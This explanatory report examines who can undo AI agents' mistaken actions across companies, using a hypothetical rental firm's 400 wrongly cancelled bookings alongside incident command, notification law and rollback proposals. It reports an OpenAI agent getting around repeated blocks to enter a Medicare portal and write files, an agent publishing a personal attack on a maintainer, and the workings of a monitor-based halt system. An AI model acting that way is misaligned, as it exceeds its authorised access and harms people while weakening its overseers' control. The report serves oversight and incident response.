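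In March 2026, a US federal court issued a preliminary injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The court held that a user's permission for a shopping agent does not override a merchant's express prohibition, as the lawyer Patel explains. If that reasoning holds, a firm can't use an agent to cancel a wrong order on the website of a supplier that bans agents, so a person has to do it.

### Disclosure

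The cancellation emails contained false information, so the firm can correct them by telling customers the truth. An email that reveals something true is much harder to put right. Suppose the agent had also attached a file with all 400 customers' names, addresses and driver's license numbers. The firm could ask the recipients to delete their copies, but it couldn't check that they had.

Waghmare and Sufi count a sent email as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message. Their rules let a company put some other actions in a milder class if it first saves a copy, which it can use to restore a lost record. This doesn't apply to disclosures, because a backup can't make a leaked record private again.

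The firm can sometimes make the leaked information less useful. It can replace a password within minutes, and a bank can issue a new card number, but a customer can't easily change their home address. If the agent sent a link to the file instead of an attachment, the firm can switch off the link and may be able to check the log to see who had already opened it.

Nobody can take the information back, so the law focuses on warning people. Under the GDPR, a firm must normally report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. If the rental firm discovered the attachment at 9 a.m. on Saturday, it would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to report the breach.

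### The rental firm's refunds and emails

The rental firm's agent sent no such file, so the firm only has to deal with the refunds and cancellation emails. If each booking cost $400, the refunds total $160,000.

| What went out | Can anyone reverse it? | Who has to act | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund that the payment company has not yet sent | Perhaps, by cancelling it | The payment company, at the firm's request | Until it sends the refund, which may be only hours |
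| A refund on its way to the customer's bank | No, but the customer can pay again | The customer | In practice, until the customer collects the car |
| A cancellation email | No, but the firm can correct it | The firm | Before the customer makes other plans |
| A car that the customer has since booked elsewhere | Sometimes | The customer | The other company's cancellation deadline |

The firm should ask the payment company about unsent refunds first, because the chance to stop them expires soonest, though it is probably too late for most of them. Gmail's "undo send" only delays a message for up to 30 seconds, and Outlook's recall generally works only within one organization, so neither would remove the emails from customers' inboxes on Saturday.

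Reinstating all the bookings and charging everyone again would be a mistake, even though the firm may still have the customers' card details. Customers who had made other plans could dispute the new charge for months, with the firm's own cancellation email as evidence. Each dispute would cost the firm the $400 and probably a fee.

It would do better to hold the cars that are still available and phone the customers, starting with the earliest pick-up times. Customers who still want a car can have their booking back and pay at the desk. A refund can take a week or more to appear on a card statement, so staff should be ready to explain why customers have to pay again before the first payment has come back.

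## Running the response when no one commands every company

On Saturday morning, someone at the rental firm has to decide which calls to make first and keep track of who has promised what. Emergency services and software companies give this job to an *incident commander*, who has the authority to direct the response. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend handling AI security, including incident response, within an organization's existing framework, so the firm doesn't need a special procedure for agents. But the commander's authority comes from the rental firm, and other companies have to make many of Saturday's repairs.

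### What an incident commander does

The US Incident Command System grew out of California's wildfires of 1970, when fire crews from different agencies struggled to work together because they used different terms, radios and chains of command. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *National Incident Management System* (2017) describes the current version. One commander sets the objectives and approves the plan. Section chiefs run operations, planning, logistics and finance, and the commander keeps any job he or she hasn't delegated. Each responder takes orders from one supervisor, and each supervisor ideally oversees about five people. A liaison officer deals with outside organizations.

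Google's engineers adapted this for software outages. Their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) divides the response among four roles: a commander, an operations lead, a communications lead and a planning lead. Only the operations team may change the system during an incident. The book gives an invented example of an outage that gets worse because a well-meaning engineer makes a change without telling anyone. The rental firm could easily have the same problem. If a clerk charged a customer's card again while the payment company was stopping that customer's refund, the customer would pay twice.

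PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting on-call staff, publishes an incident response guide that is stricter about the commander's role. The commander should direct the work and leave tasks such as reading logs and trying out fixes to others. He or she gives each task to a named person, agrees on a time to report back, and confirms that the person has accepted it. Before a big decision, the commander asks whether anyone strongly objects, which is quicker than asking everyone to agree. During an incident, the commander outranks even the chief executive, who must explicitly take command before giving orders.

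This can help even a firm with a few branches, though it can seem excessive there, because someone busy comparing 400 bookings will probably not notice that the payment company hasn't called back.

A long incident needs more than one commander in turn. In FEMA's system, the outgoing commander briefs the new one, face to face if possible, and the staff learn when the change takes effect. Google's engineers add that the outgoing commander should not leave until the new one has clearly accepted the job. The rental firm must also tell its host and its payment company about the change, because otherwise the host's engineer might wait for approval from a commander who is off duty.

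### Unified command

When a wildfire spreads from a national forest into a city, no single agency is in charge of the whole fire. FEMA's system handles this with *unified command*, in which each agency with legal responsibility for part of the incident supplies a commander. The commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan, and a single operations chief directs the work. Each agency keeps authority over its own people.

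Companies can take part in a unified command. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, BP joined one with the US Coast Guard and other agencies. US oil-spill law made BP responsible for the cleanup and allowed the government to direct BP's work, so the government could settle a disagreement with BP.

Unified command suits the rental firm and its suppliers badly because only contracts connect them. The host has no clear legal responsibility for the cancelled weekend bookings and little reason to send a commander. The firm wants its bookings back by noon, while the host wants to protect its other customers' data and avoid anything that sounds like an admission of fault. If they can't agree on a plan, nobody can decide for them. A payment company with many thousands of merchants also can't send a senior manager to every merchant that has an incident.

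FEMA's *assisting agency* arrangement fits better. An assisting agency supplies people or services and sends a representative who can decide what it will contribute, while the original agency stays in charge. The host would only have to provide one person with the authority to approve a restore, without sharing responsibility for the firm's response that weekend.

Unified command makes more sense when an incident is large enough that several companies each face their own emergency. If a faulty update hit hundreds of firms at once, the agent vendor and the host would both have angry customers. They might well agree on which customers to help first, but they would still need to decide in advance what happens when they disagree.

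### How far the commander's orders reach

CoSAI includes an example of who may intervene when an agent misbehaves:

| Tier | Intervention | Trigger | Response time | Who has the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Soft guidance | Minor threshold breach | No fixed time | Automated |
| T2 | Active redirect | Agent approaching a boundary | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
| T3 | Pause and review | Policy breach | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
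| T4 | Immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| T5 | Emergency shutdown | Existential risk | Immediate | Head of security or an executive |

The signs in front of the times are missing from the published file, but the times are probably upper limits. The rental agent broke the manager's instruction, so this case would probably fall under T3. A small firm has no senior AI operations staff, so the duty manager would have to cover every tier that needs a person.

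Nobody can find a commander and explain the problem in ten seconds, so T4 can work only if the commander is already watching or has approved an automatic halt in advance. CoSAI also suggests running practice exercises and testing coordination with vendors in the third month of adopting its framework. Such a test would at least show whether anyone answers the vendor's emergency number on weekends.

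All five tiers control the agent. The commander can also order the firm's own staff to hold cars or phone customers. The host's engineer doesn't work for the firm and doesn't answer to the commander, who can only open a support ticket, invoke a contract clause, if there is one, or ask for a favor. PocketOS's founder resorted to a public appeal to Railway's chief executive.

A halt order can be effective inside one company. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, presents the same halt as one of the company's safety measures.

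凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops jobs. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the job's model. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alert or pause the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to remove. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns.

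Even this purpose-built system would miss the ten seconds in CoSAI's table, if CoSAI means the time until the agent has stopped. The difference matters little for an agent that takes 10 actions a minute, since it could take only about 6 more in 35 seconds. The time before the order to stop can matter much more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) has a rule that teams should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a warning was false. The same agent could take 300 actions in those 30 minutes.

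Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs. A rental firm whose agent runs on an OpenAI model can't use Control Room, although OpenAI has separate ways to shut down the services it provides to customers.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on September 24 gave the government's first public account. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent, an internal model, to look into public spending on medicine. After being blocked repeatedly, it got around the blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server. The government believed that the agent had seen no personal information.

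The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the breach's impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). But the government was angry that OpenAI had taken so long to report the breach and had done so by writing to a public mailbox. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI confirms that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorization, and apologizes for the access and the response.

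Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates below are in Australian time, so the breach falls on June 19 instead of June 18.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old training and test runs |
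| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, find the email in a daily check |
| September 14 | They begin to test whether the weakness is real |
| September 15 | They confirm it |

Services Australia also reported the email to the Australian Cyber Security Centre on September 15. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), it did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22, even though the original email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

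A 35-second halt would not have prevented most of this delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the agent had long since finished by then. A halt could have helped on June 19 only if a person or monitoring software had noticed what the agent was doing at the time. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to send a complete account. I think that is the more important lesson for a commander, because the agency needed very little information to close the weakness and check its logs.

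Services Australia was slow too. No one read the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency asked its first question 12 days after receiving it. The delay is partly understandable, because the address was for tip-offs from the public and the agency had to check whether the message was genuine.

The cleanup was small, but neither organization could do all of it. OpenAI said in its email that the model had created a small test file on the server. Only Services Australia could properly remove that file, because OpenAI would have had to enter the server again without permission. If OpenAI's logs contained copies of the non-public files, only OpenAI could delete those. Neither organization could give the other orders, so they needed to agree on what to delete and what to keep as evidence.

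### Duties to notify and duties to repair

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), also known as SP 800-61 revision 3, recommends that organizations include relevant suppliers in planning, response and recovery. It also recommends carrying out the response plan with those suppliers once someone declares an incident, and checking backups before restoring from them. This is sensible advice for the rental firm, but it is guidance, so the host has to follow it only if a contract or another rule requires it.

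The rental firm's case may not count as an incident under NIST's definition, which comes from US federal law. The definition covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", or that break the law or a security policy, and the firm's AI agent had permission for every action it took. The firm's own response plan should therefore cover costly mistakes as well as security failures.

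Reporting laws do create duties for other companies, but these are mostly duties to tell someone:

| Rule | Who must tell whom | How soon | Must the company repair a customer's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A data processor tells the controller about a personal data breach | Without undue delay | Possibly, under its separate security duties |
| The EU's NIS2 Directive | A covered company, such as a cloud provider, tells the authorities about a significant incident, and its customers where appropriate | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | No, though it must manage backups for its own services |
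| DORA | A financial firm tells its regulator about a major incident | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of noticing it | No, though its technology providers' contracts must promise help |
| US bank regulators' notification rule | A service provider tells its bank customers about a disruption likely to last at least four hours | As soon as possible | No |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A developer of the most advanced models tells the state about a critical safety incident | Normally 15 days | No |

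A company can comply fully with a notification rule without repairing the damage. If the rental firm's host promptly and accurately reported that the agent had cancelled 400 bookings, the customers would still have no cars, and the commander, who already knows what happened, would still need someone to fix it. The host would probably not have to send a notice at all, because its own systems worked correctly.

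Notification can be very useful when the outsider knows first, as OpenAI did in Australia. But the laws in the table mostly apply to the organization that suffers an incident or to its suppliers, and OpenAI was not a supplier of the Medicare portal. California's law applies directly to AI developers, but it covers very serious events, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. An agent reading some unpublished statistics would probably not qualify. According to Xinhua, the Australian government's taskforce is examining whether OpenAI broke the law and whether current laws are adequate.

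Reporting also takes time during the repair. A commander with a 24-hour or 72-hour deadline should assign the report to someone who isn't working on the bookings.

### A timed log of the response

The log below covers the rental firm's response from the first complaint to the last restored booking. All the times are invented. The agent starts at 6 p.m. on Friday, takes 10 actions a minute, and finishes its 1,200 actions at 8 p.m. The firm has no recovery account, and its staff can't reinstate cancelled bookings themselves. Its contract doesn't require the host to do a restore.

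| Time | What happens | Whom the commander waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 18:20 | A customer replies to a cancellation email, but nobody reads the mailbox overnight | |
| Sat 08:00 | A clerk finds the complaints and phones the duty manager | |
| 08:10 | The duty manager takes command and appoints one person to lead the repairs and another to deal with customers | |
| 08:15 | Staff pause the agent in the vendor's dashboard and ask the vendor whether any copy is still running | The vendor, until 09:00 |
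| 08:20 | Staff ask the payment company to stop any unsent refunds | The payment company, until 10:00 |
| 08:25 | The branches hold the remaining cars and record rentals on paper, while other staff phone customers | |
| 08:30 | Staff open an urgent ticket with the database host | The host's support desk, until 10:00 |
| 09:00 | The vendor confirms that the agent has stopped | |
| 09:30 | Staff book 40 cars online from a competitor, to replace those already rented to walk-in customers | |
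| 10:00 | The payment company has stopped 20 refunds. The host replies and wants written approval from the firm's registered contact | |
| 10:40 | Staff reach the contact, who is on vacation, and send the approval | The host's manager, until 12:00 |
| 12:00 | The host's manager agrees to help, and an engineer compares the bookings with Thursday night's copy | The host's engineer, until 14:00 |
| 14:00 | The host sends a list of proposed changes. The duty manager hands over command and gives the host the new commander's name | |
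| 14:40 | After staff have checked the cars and the customers' answers, the new commander approves 290 bookings | The host's engineer, until 15:00 |
| 15:00 | The 290 bookings are back in the database | |
| 15:05 | Another 10 customers want their bookings back but must first cancel cars they have booked elsewhere | Another rental company, until 17:05 |
| 17:10 | The commander sends the host the last 10 bookings | The host's engineer, until 17:30 |
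| 17:30 | The last booking is back in the database | |

The firm has restored 300 bookings and found replacement cars for 40 customers. The other 60 have made different plans and keep their refunds.

The response lasts 9 hours and 20 minutes from when the duty manager takes command. For 7 hours and 30 minutes of that time, the next step towards restoring the bookings depends on another company. The host's engineer works for 2 hours and 40 minutes of this period. Getting the host to answer and agree takes 2 hours and 50 minutes, and the other rental company accounts for the remaining 2 hours.

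The commander can still do a lot during these waits. With paper records, staff can give a customer who arrives at 9 a.m. a car six hours before the booking is back in the database. Each request to another company should have a deadline and a next step if the deadline passes. For example, if the host's support desk hasn't replied by 9 a.m., staff could phone the host's sales representative, who may know an engineer's number.

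If the host had agreed in advance to help and already had the firm's written approval, the first 290 bookings would have been restored by 1 p.m. instead of 3 p.m. This would have saved the 40 minutes the firm spent finding its contact and the 80 minutes the host's manager spent deciding.

The firm itself caused the longest delay in the log by leaving the first complaint unread in the mailbox for 13 hours and 40 minutes. When the complaint arrived, the agent had been working for 20 minutes and had reached only about 67 customers. If someone had read it and stopped the agent within five minutes, about 83 customers would have lost their bookings instead of 400.

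## Where no party owns the correction, and how it could be assigned

Even if the rental firm had stopped its agent after 83 cancellations, it would have needed the database host to restore those bookings. The table shows who can take each step of the correction and who must. It assumes that the firm is on the standard terms compared earlier, has no recovery account and kept no copy of the bookings. It adds a seventh step, deciding which repair comes first, because several companies have repairs to make. "Part power" means a party can do only part of the step.

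| Step | Model provider | Agent vendor | Rental firm | Database host | Counterparties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | Neither | Power | Both | Neither | Power |
| Stop the agent | Power | Power | Both | Part power | Part power |
| Find a copy of the bookings | Neither | Neither | Duty | Power | Part power |
| Restore the bookings | Neither | Neither | Duty | Power | Neither |
| Compensate the customers | Neither | Neither | Duty, part power | Neither | Part power |
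| Reconcile old and new bookings | Neither | Neither | Duty, part power | Part power | Part power |
| Set the order of repairs | Neither | Neither | Part power | Part power | Part power |

The rental firm has every duty in the table, but it has full power only to notice the error and stop the agent. The host has the power to find and restore the bookings but no clear duty to do so, although the GDPR might give it one. Nobody has full power over the last three steps, and nobody has a duty to set the order of repairs.

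### The gaps and their causes

The most frustrating gap involves the host's copy of the bookings, because an engineer could restore them from it. The host keeps this copy for its own emergencies, and nobody has agreed when a customer may ask for it. Customers who ask can therefore get different answers, as they did at Railway.

Merging old bookings with new ones is difficult because no company has all the necessary information. The host can see which rows have changed, the branches know which cars are out, and only the customers know whether they have booked elsewhere. theCUBE Research's *Beyond Shared Responsibility* gives the example of an agent that changes a customer's record, triggers a payment and sends a message. After restoring the database, the company still doesn't know which of those actions were correct, and reversing all of them could destroy legitimate work.

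An error can also spread to companies that have no column in the table. Suppose the firm's database sends updates to an insurer that covers each rental. On Friday evening the insurer receives 400 cancellations and ends 400 policies. If the host restores the bookings on Saturday and nobody tells the insurer, customers could drive away uninsured. The firm may not even have a list of the companies that received the updates. Reid and colleagues suggest *taint tracing*, which labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label as the data moves. They propose it for malicious instructions that pass between agents, but it would also suit mistaken cancellations.

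Sometimes nobody can find the company or person behind an agent. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib after its proposed code was rejected. The agent's operator remained unidentified for over a week, according to *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), and OpenClaw's license disclaims liability. In a similar case described in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion by an agent. But it had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was responsible, or to ask OpenAI to intervene. The connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations met.

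The rental firm knows who its vendor is, but the vendor could go out of business, and the pause button and the agent's logs might disappear with it. The rental firm would then have to revoke the agent's credentials at three other companies and work out from those companies' records what the agent had done.

The suppliers' liability caps leave a gap in compensation, because the firm must bear at least $288,000 of its hypothetical $300,000 loss. If the firm can't afford that, some of the loss passes to its customers, who may get a refund but have nobody to pay for a more expensive replacement car.

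The order of repairs matters because a correct repair can cause trouble if it comes too early. If staff tell customers that their bookings are back before anyone has checked the cars, some customers will arrive and find no car. The firm's incident commander can set the order for its own staff, but the host may put another customer's emergency first, and the payment company may process requests in the order they arrive.

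### Failures beyond one organization's reach

Reid and colleagues give an example of a failure that one company can't repair alone. A company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace. During several days of negotiation, someone realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new limit. The seller acted in good faith, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

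This table shows who could act on each type of failure. A "framework" here is the set of rules and shared systems that organizations accept when their agents deal with each other.

| Failure | What one organization can't do alone | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Records don't match up across companies | Reconstruct what happened | The framework's participants, with verified identities, a tamper-evident log and signed records |
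| An agent makes an unauthorized deal | Withdraw from the deal | The deploying organization, by reviewing large commitments, and the framework, with a waiting period |
| An agent passes on data without the conditions attached to it | Control what the recipient does | The deploying organization, by filtering messages, and all participants, with a joint response plan |
| Harm is visible only across many companies | See the whole pattern | The framework, with shared incident reports and monitoring |
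| An agent has no verifiable identity | Make every operator identify its agents | Operators that adopt voluntary standards, with help from public infrastructure |
| An agent copies itself and keeps running | Shut down every copy | The deploying organization, in part, with limits on spending and computing power |

Many of these measures need a framework, which the rental firm and its host don't have. The closest substitute is their contract, which could include a joint response plan. The firm could also add a waiting period on its own by holding refunds and emails for an hour.

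Even organizations with a framework may find that their vendors use incompatible identity standards, and no institution is clearly responsible for making them work together. The problem is worse in open environments, where agents interact without common rules. Reid and colleagues note that rollback there would have to cover registries run by different operators, who have no forum for coordinating and no clear legal protection if they act together. No standards body has brought these operators together, and an operator that stopped a shared system to contain an error might be liable for the interruption.

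This fairly describes what is missing when many agents interact, but much of the rental firm's problem is simpler, because a host can promise to restore a customer's bookings on a Saturday without a new institution.

### What the cyber agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They advise requiring human approval for high-impact actions and adding checkpoints where an error would be serious, such as when deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, so that the agent can't classify its own actions as harmless. The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would protect the evidence needed for a repair.

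They also recommend a rollback mechanism, but it is meant to return a system to "known-good agent behaviours". This could mean replacing a faulty version of the rental agent with last week's version, which would not restore the 400 cancelled bookings.

For outside components, they recommend checking where each one comes from, keeping a register of trusted ones, and allowing only approved versions of tools. These measures help keep unsafe software out but don't establish whether the company behind a tool keeps old data or will help restore it, so the rental firm should check both.

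The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and, until standards mature, to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. Few companies that already rely on agents will follow this strictly, but it would have been good advice for the rental firm, whose agent could cancel and refund paid bookings without anyone's approval.

### How often do these failures happen?

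Nobody has a reliable count of these cases, because counts depend on what somebody chose to make public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that there is no dedicated, secure system for comprehensive incident reporting, and that uncertainty about liability can discourage organizations from sharing what they know.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) has the largest such count cited here. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, research, the security press and online discussions. They used the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organization without an outside attacker.

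The study's method is clear enough to justify using its count, but only as a rough tally of public reports. The published categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Halamish and Tokarev describe the 188 as cases of direct harm in one place and as cases involving production environments in another, which are different criteria. Their examples include robotaxis that stopped in traffic and a user who reported that an agent had wiped much of a Windows drive. They also list three separate bills of exactly $47,000, which could be three versions of one story. Cyera, the security company that published the study, sells a product for controlling agents.

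A complete list of damage still wouldn't show how often anyone repaired it. Halamish and Tokarev list 65 incidents under deletion and code destruction but don't say how often the data was recovered. They also write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, although the recovery was apparently complete.

Another widely repeated figure is that 88% of organizations can't roll back an agent's actions without disruption. A press release from the data-recovery company Rubrik and *Your AI agent deletes critical data* (2026), a CIO article by a Rubrik executive, both attribute the figure to a report from Rubrik Zero Labs, the company's research arm.

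In the original report, Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026), 88% of respondents wanted an "undo" button for specific agent actions, and none said they had one. The press release misreported the 88% as the share who lacked the button. Rubrik Zero Labs gives the number of respondents, 1,625, and the polling company, Wakefield Research, but not the wording of the question or the dates of the survey. Rubrik (2025) gave much more detail about an earlier Wakefield survey with the same number of respondents, but we can't assume those details apply to this one. Without the wording of the question, the 88% figure is no use as evidence and should be dropped.

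Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a better-documented survey, also contradicts the claim that nobody can undo an agent's actions. It reports answers from 804 senior decision-makers in nine countries, collected in December 2025 and January 2026. All worked at organizations that had at least $500 million in annual revenue and already used agents. Of these, 30% said they had robust, fully tested rollback, and 43% said their recovery processes did not cover every agent or type of incident. This survey too was supported by Rubrik, which sells a product called Agent Rewind that undoes agents' changes. The answers also reflect what large organizations believe about themselves, not whether their suppliers would help on a weekend.

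A firm can still decide what to spend without knowing the general rate. A precaution is worth buying if

chance of an incident in a year × loss it would prevent > yearly cost

Suppose precautions costing the rental firm $3,000 a year would prevent $150,000 of the $300,000 loss. They pay for themselves if the chance of such an incident is above 2% a year, or one in 50 years. The chance could easily be higher than that at a firm that lets an agent cancel bookings without approval.

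### Naming a correction owner

A *correction owner* is a party named in advance who must get an agent's wrong action undone or compensated for. The firm should name one for each type of action, because different companies can correct different things. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component works well for this if it also covers corrections.

| Agent's action | Correction owner | What the owner needs beforehand |
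|---|---|---|
| Changes or deletes a booking | The database host | A copy of the booking and the firm's standing approval |
| Issues a refund | The rental firm's finance manager | A contact at the payment company who can stop unsent refunds |
| Emails a customer | The branch manager | Customers' phone numbers, stored outside the booking system |
| Orders a car from a supplier | The rental firm's finance manager | The supplier's cancellation terms and a login that a person can use |

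The firm still answers to its customers for all four actions, as it would under the Agent Owner idea. Writing the list might take an afternoon, but paying somebody to be available at weekends costs more. theCUBE Research also recommends deciding who may declare the business safe to resume, which would stop a branch from turning the agent back on while staff are still comparing bookings.

The person listed as responsible for a correction also needs the authority to make it. Nguyen and colleagues call it "nominal responsibility" when a person is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene. The finance manager therefore needs permission to spend money without waiting for the firm's owner to wake up.

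### Making restoration possible

The host can be the correction owner for bookings only if it agrees to a *right to restoration*. The contract should cover records that the customer's agent changed with valid commands, since a promise limited to the host's failures would not have helped on Saturday. It should also specify how soon an engineer will start, what the work costs, and that the host will not overwrite later changes. Stating that help is not an admission of fault would remove one reason for the host to delay.

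In the invented Saturday log, the host's engineer worked for 2 hours and 40 minutes, which would cost the firm about $670 at $250 an hour. The host would probably also want a monthly fee for keeping someone on call and a limit on how many customers it must help at once.

Providers should also give people and programs the same undo window, as Railway has done since the PocketOS deletion. The provider's main cost is storage. If its customers delete one terabyte a day, a 48-hour window means keeping about two terabytes, and a 30-day window about 30. Some customers will still need immediate deletion, so the provider could offer it as a separate command that agents' credentials don't allow.

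With a recovery account and its own nightly copy, the firm's entries for finding and restoring the bookings would change from "Duty" to "Both". Staff could have started comparing bookings before 9 a.m. on Saturday instead of waiting for the host until noon. The firm would have to pay for storage and regular tests, and protect another powerful login.

The firm and its host should test this with a timed drill. They could create ten test bookings, have the agent cancel them, and call the host's emergency number on a Saturday. They should record the time from the first complaint to the last restored booking and compare it with the retention window and customers' pick-up times. A drill might take each company half a day.

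A large host can't hold live drills with every customer. If it has 5,000 customers and spends two hours a year on each, the drills will take 10,000 hours a year, the work of about five full-time engineers. It could instead let customers restore a backup into a separate test database themselves, and hold live drills with only a few.

For some actions, nobody will be able to offer a remedy. The firm should block these actions or require a person to approve each one. Waghmare and Sufi's analysis showed that this slows work and causes frequent interruptions. The firm can keep the disruption tolerable by blocking a few dangerous actions, such as permanent deletion and bulk emails, and giving the agent a limited budget for the rest.

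System providers, such as hosts, could also reject destructive requests from any agent without a working contact for its owner. This would prevent an untraceable agent from deleting a customer's records, but not from posting insults on its own website.

### Rollback as shared infrastructure

A small firm would find it tedious to make separate agreements with every supplier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "rollback infrastructure", which consists of mechanisms that void or undo an agent's actions and interfaces for performing or requesting this. One use it suggests is reversing mistaken financial transactions.

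The rental firm might use such an interface to send a standard request containing the action's ID number, proof of the firm's authority and a deadline. The host, the payment company and the insurer could each reply that they had restored the record, compensated for the action, found that the record had since changed, or refused the request. The commander would then have a list of unfinished repairs by 9 a.m. without making a dozen phone calls.

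Companies could agree on a message format for reversal requests fairly easily, but they would also have to agree on who may send a request, who pays for the work and who is liable for a wrong reversal. Card networks and stock exchanges have settled these questions for their own transactions, but they can require their members to accept the rules. A database host and an insurer have no common organization that could impose such rules, so shared rollback will probably start inside marketplaces and large software platforms.

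### Objections

A correction owner needs enough access to correct one type of action and a contract with anyone whose help is essential. The owner doesn't have to accept the blame or control the whole chain, which no single owner could do with five or more companies involved.

Nguyen and colleagues take this objection further. From a review of 15 papers and 27 expert interviews, they argue that some arrangements of companies and systems make accountability impossible however hard people try. OpenClaw met 17 of their 20 conditions for this impossibility. The researchers also say accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. Giving the host a duty to restore bookings is one such change. An anonymous agent on the open web has nobody to sign the contract, so the objection holds there and the other side has to rely on refusing risky requests.

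A right to undo might also make firms careless, since they could let an agent run freely and send the host a list of errors afterwards. Charging for each restore would discourage this, and firms would still bear many costs that a restore doesn't remove. In the Saturday log, 60 customers made other plans and kept their refunds, so the firm lost $24,000 in rentals even though the repair went fairly well.

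Abuse is a more serious risk. A firm that had priced its cars too low could blame its agent and restore an earlier state to cancel the bookings. The right to restore should therefore cover only the records that the agent changed, and only if nobody else has relied on them since. A customer with a confirmed booking should be able to keep it unless a separate rule, such as the law of mistake, allows the firm to cancel. The host should log every request so that people can notice if a firm reports mistakes only when it gains from reversing them.

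Finally, keeping old data for longer can conflict with duties to delete it. Under the GDPR, organizations may not keep personal data for longer than they need it, and people can often have their data erased. An organization that receives an erasure request must act without undue delay and normally respond within a month. Keeping old data for 48 hours is fairly easy to justify, but keeping every customer's full record for a year in case an agent makes a mistake would be much harder.

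The firm can reduce the conflict by saving only the fields the agent changes. To reverse a cancellation, it needs the booking number, the old status and perhaps the price, but not another copy of the customer's driver's license. It should also keep a short list of erasure requests, identified by customer number, outside the backups. After any restore, staff can use the list to delete those customers' data again before the agent or anyone else uses it.
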